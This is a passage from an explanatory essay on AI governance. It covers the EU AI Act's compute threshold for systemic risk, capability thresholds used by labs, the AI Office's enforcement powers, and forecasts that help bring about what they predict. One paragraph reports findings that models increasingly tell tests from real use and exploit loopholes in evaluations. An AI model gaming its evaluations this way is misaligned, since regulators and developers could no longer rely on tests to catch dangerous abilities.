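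Language models developed in the opposite way. They are trained on an enormous range of text before anyone applies them to a particular task, and one model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that they were unlike anything he had anticipated and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still believed his broader picture fitted well, and in some ways it does. At Google DeepMind, for instance, AI systems do many separate jobs within a research programme that people direct. But one customer can use a model to translate while another uses the same model as an agent that works alone for hours. Whether the danger lies in one agent or in many services therefore depends partly on how people use a model, and safety researchers have to prepare for both.

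### Thresholds for compute and for capability

Lawmakers who write rules for future models also have to describe them without knowing their design. The EU's AI Act does this partly by the amount of computation used in training. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", which subjects it to stricter rules. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or reasonably expecting to.

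A common estimate of the compute needed to pretrain a language model is six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would therefore just cross the line:

6 × 10^11 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can tell before training starts whether a model will cross it, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. The weakness of a threshold is that compute measures ability only indirectly, and the amount needed for a given ability changes. If better methods cut that amount to a third each year, a developer in 2026 would need only about 4 × 10^23 calculations, far below the threshold, to match a model trained at the threshold in 2023.

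Reasoning models weakened the relation further. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning counts towards the Act's total because it is training, but the computing a finished model uses to answer a question does not. Suppose one model takes 2 × 10^25 calculations to train and answers immediately, while another takes 5 × 10^24 and reasons for an hour. The second might be much better at finding flaws in software, but only the first would cross the threshold.

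The threshold also catches too many models as computing gets cheaper. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one. A higher threshold would reduce paperwork for ordinary models but make it easier to miss a small model that reasons well.

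Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models directly before release, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later its AI Office sent model developers its first formal questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), all of which a regulator would want to track if it didn't trust compute. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36, which is few for a class that may soon include dozens of models.

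Laboratories mostly use capability thresholds, which call for more protection once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025. That year several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A capability threshold applies equally to a large model and to a small one that reasons for longer, so a change of method affects it less.

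However, this approach is only as good as its tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Most of these plans are also voluntary, and a company that judges its own model has a reason to find it below the capability threshold. Outsiders can check compute much more easily. A regulator could use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what restrictions they need. It would also need some way to require testing of a model below the compute threshold.

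Planners can also use capability thresholds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, any plan that assumes slow progress should be rethought. If that means a time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, the 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026 would have to double about 1.6 times. That would take under six months at METR's latest rate and eleven at the old one. Because a time horizon doesn't measure reliable work on real projects, reaching 80 hours would be a reason to review the plan but wouldn't prove that AI had crossed the threshold. Sarma and colleagues also advise against automatic responses. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little after any of them.

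### Forecasts that change what happens

People who hear that powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it, may conclude that nothing they do matters. Others may invest in it, join a laboratory or start a rival one, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. Moore's law is the usual example, because the chip industry adopted the trend as a target. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who first observed the trend, as saying in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. In 1994 the American chip industry's association used the law as the baseline for a shared plan, which helped companies, investors and governments work to the same dates.

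Such a forecast can increase effort, but it can't guarantee that the effort will work. Experts forecast cheap nuclear power, but American plants turned out far more expensive than predicted. Chip companies could meet their target only because physics allowed smaller transistors and engineers kept finding ways to make them. A forecast of powerful AI might likewise bring it sooner by attracting money, but it can't provide an idea that researchers still lack. The rising investment that forecasters cite as evidence may be partly a result of their forecasts.

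A forecast that someone will build powerful AI doesn't justify fatalism, because it leaves open who will build it, how well they will test it and whether governments will be ready. The forecast also holds only if nobody stops the process, and some people who expect powerful AI soon try to slow it down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that in September Amodei called for outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Two months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model.

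But Anthropic is still building such models, and fatalism can encourage that too. A company that thinks its rivals will build powerful AI anyway may decide it might as well do so first. That reasoning doesn't apply to a group that can make a binding agreement, which is why the exemption matters. Some governments want to cooperate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading an effort to create an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed up and the EU supports the plan, but the United States opposes international regulation.

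Forecasters can make fatalism less likely by stating what their forecasts depend on. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials can learn little from a single probability about whether their choices could change it. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 if companies continue as they are, and a 40% chance if the leading governments agree to limit training. Officials who hear only the first number may think the matter is settled. With the second, they can see that an agreement would lower the chance by 30 percentage points, and that they would still need to prepare for the 40% chance that powerful AI arrives anyway.
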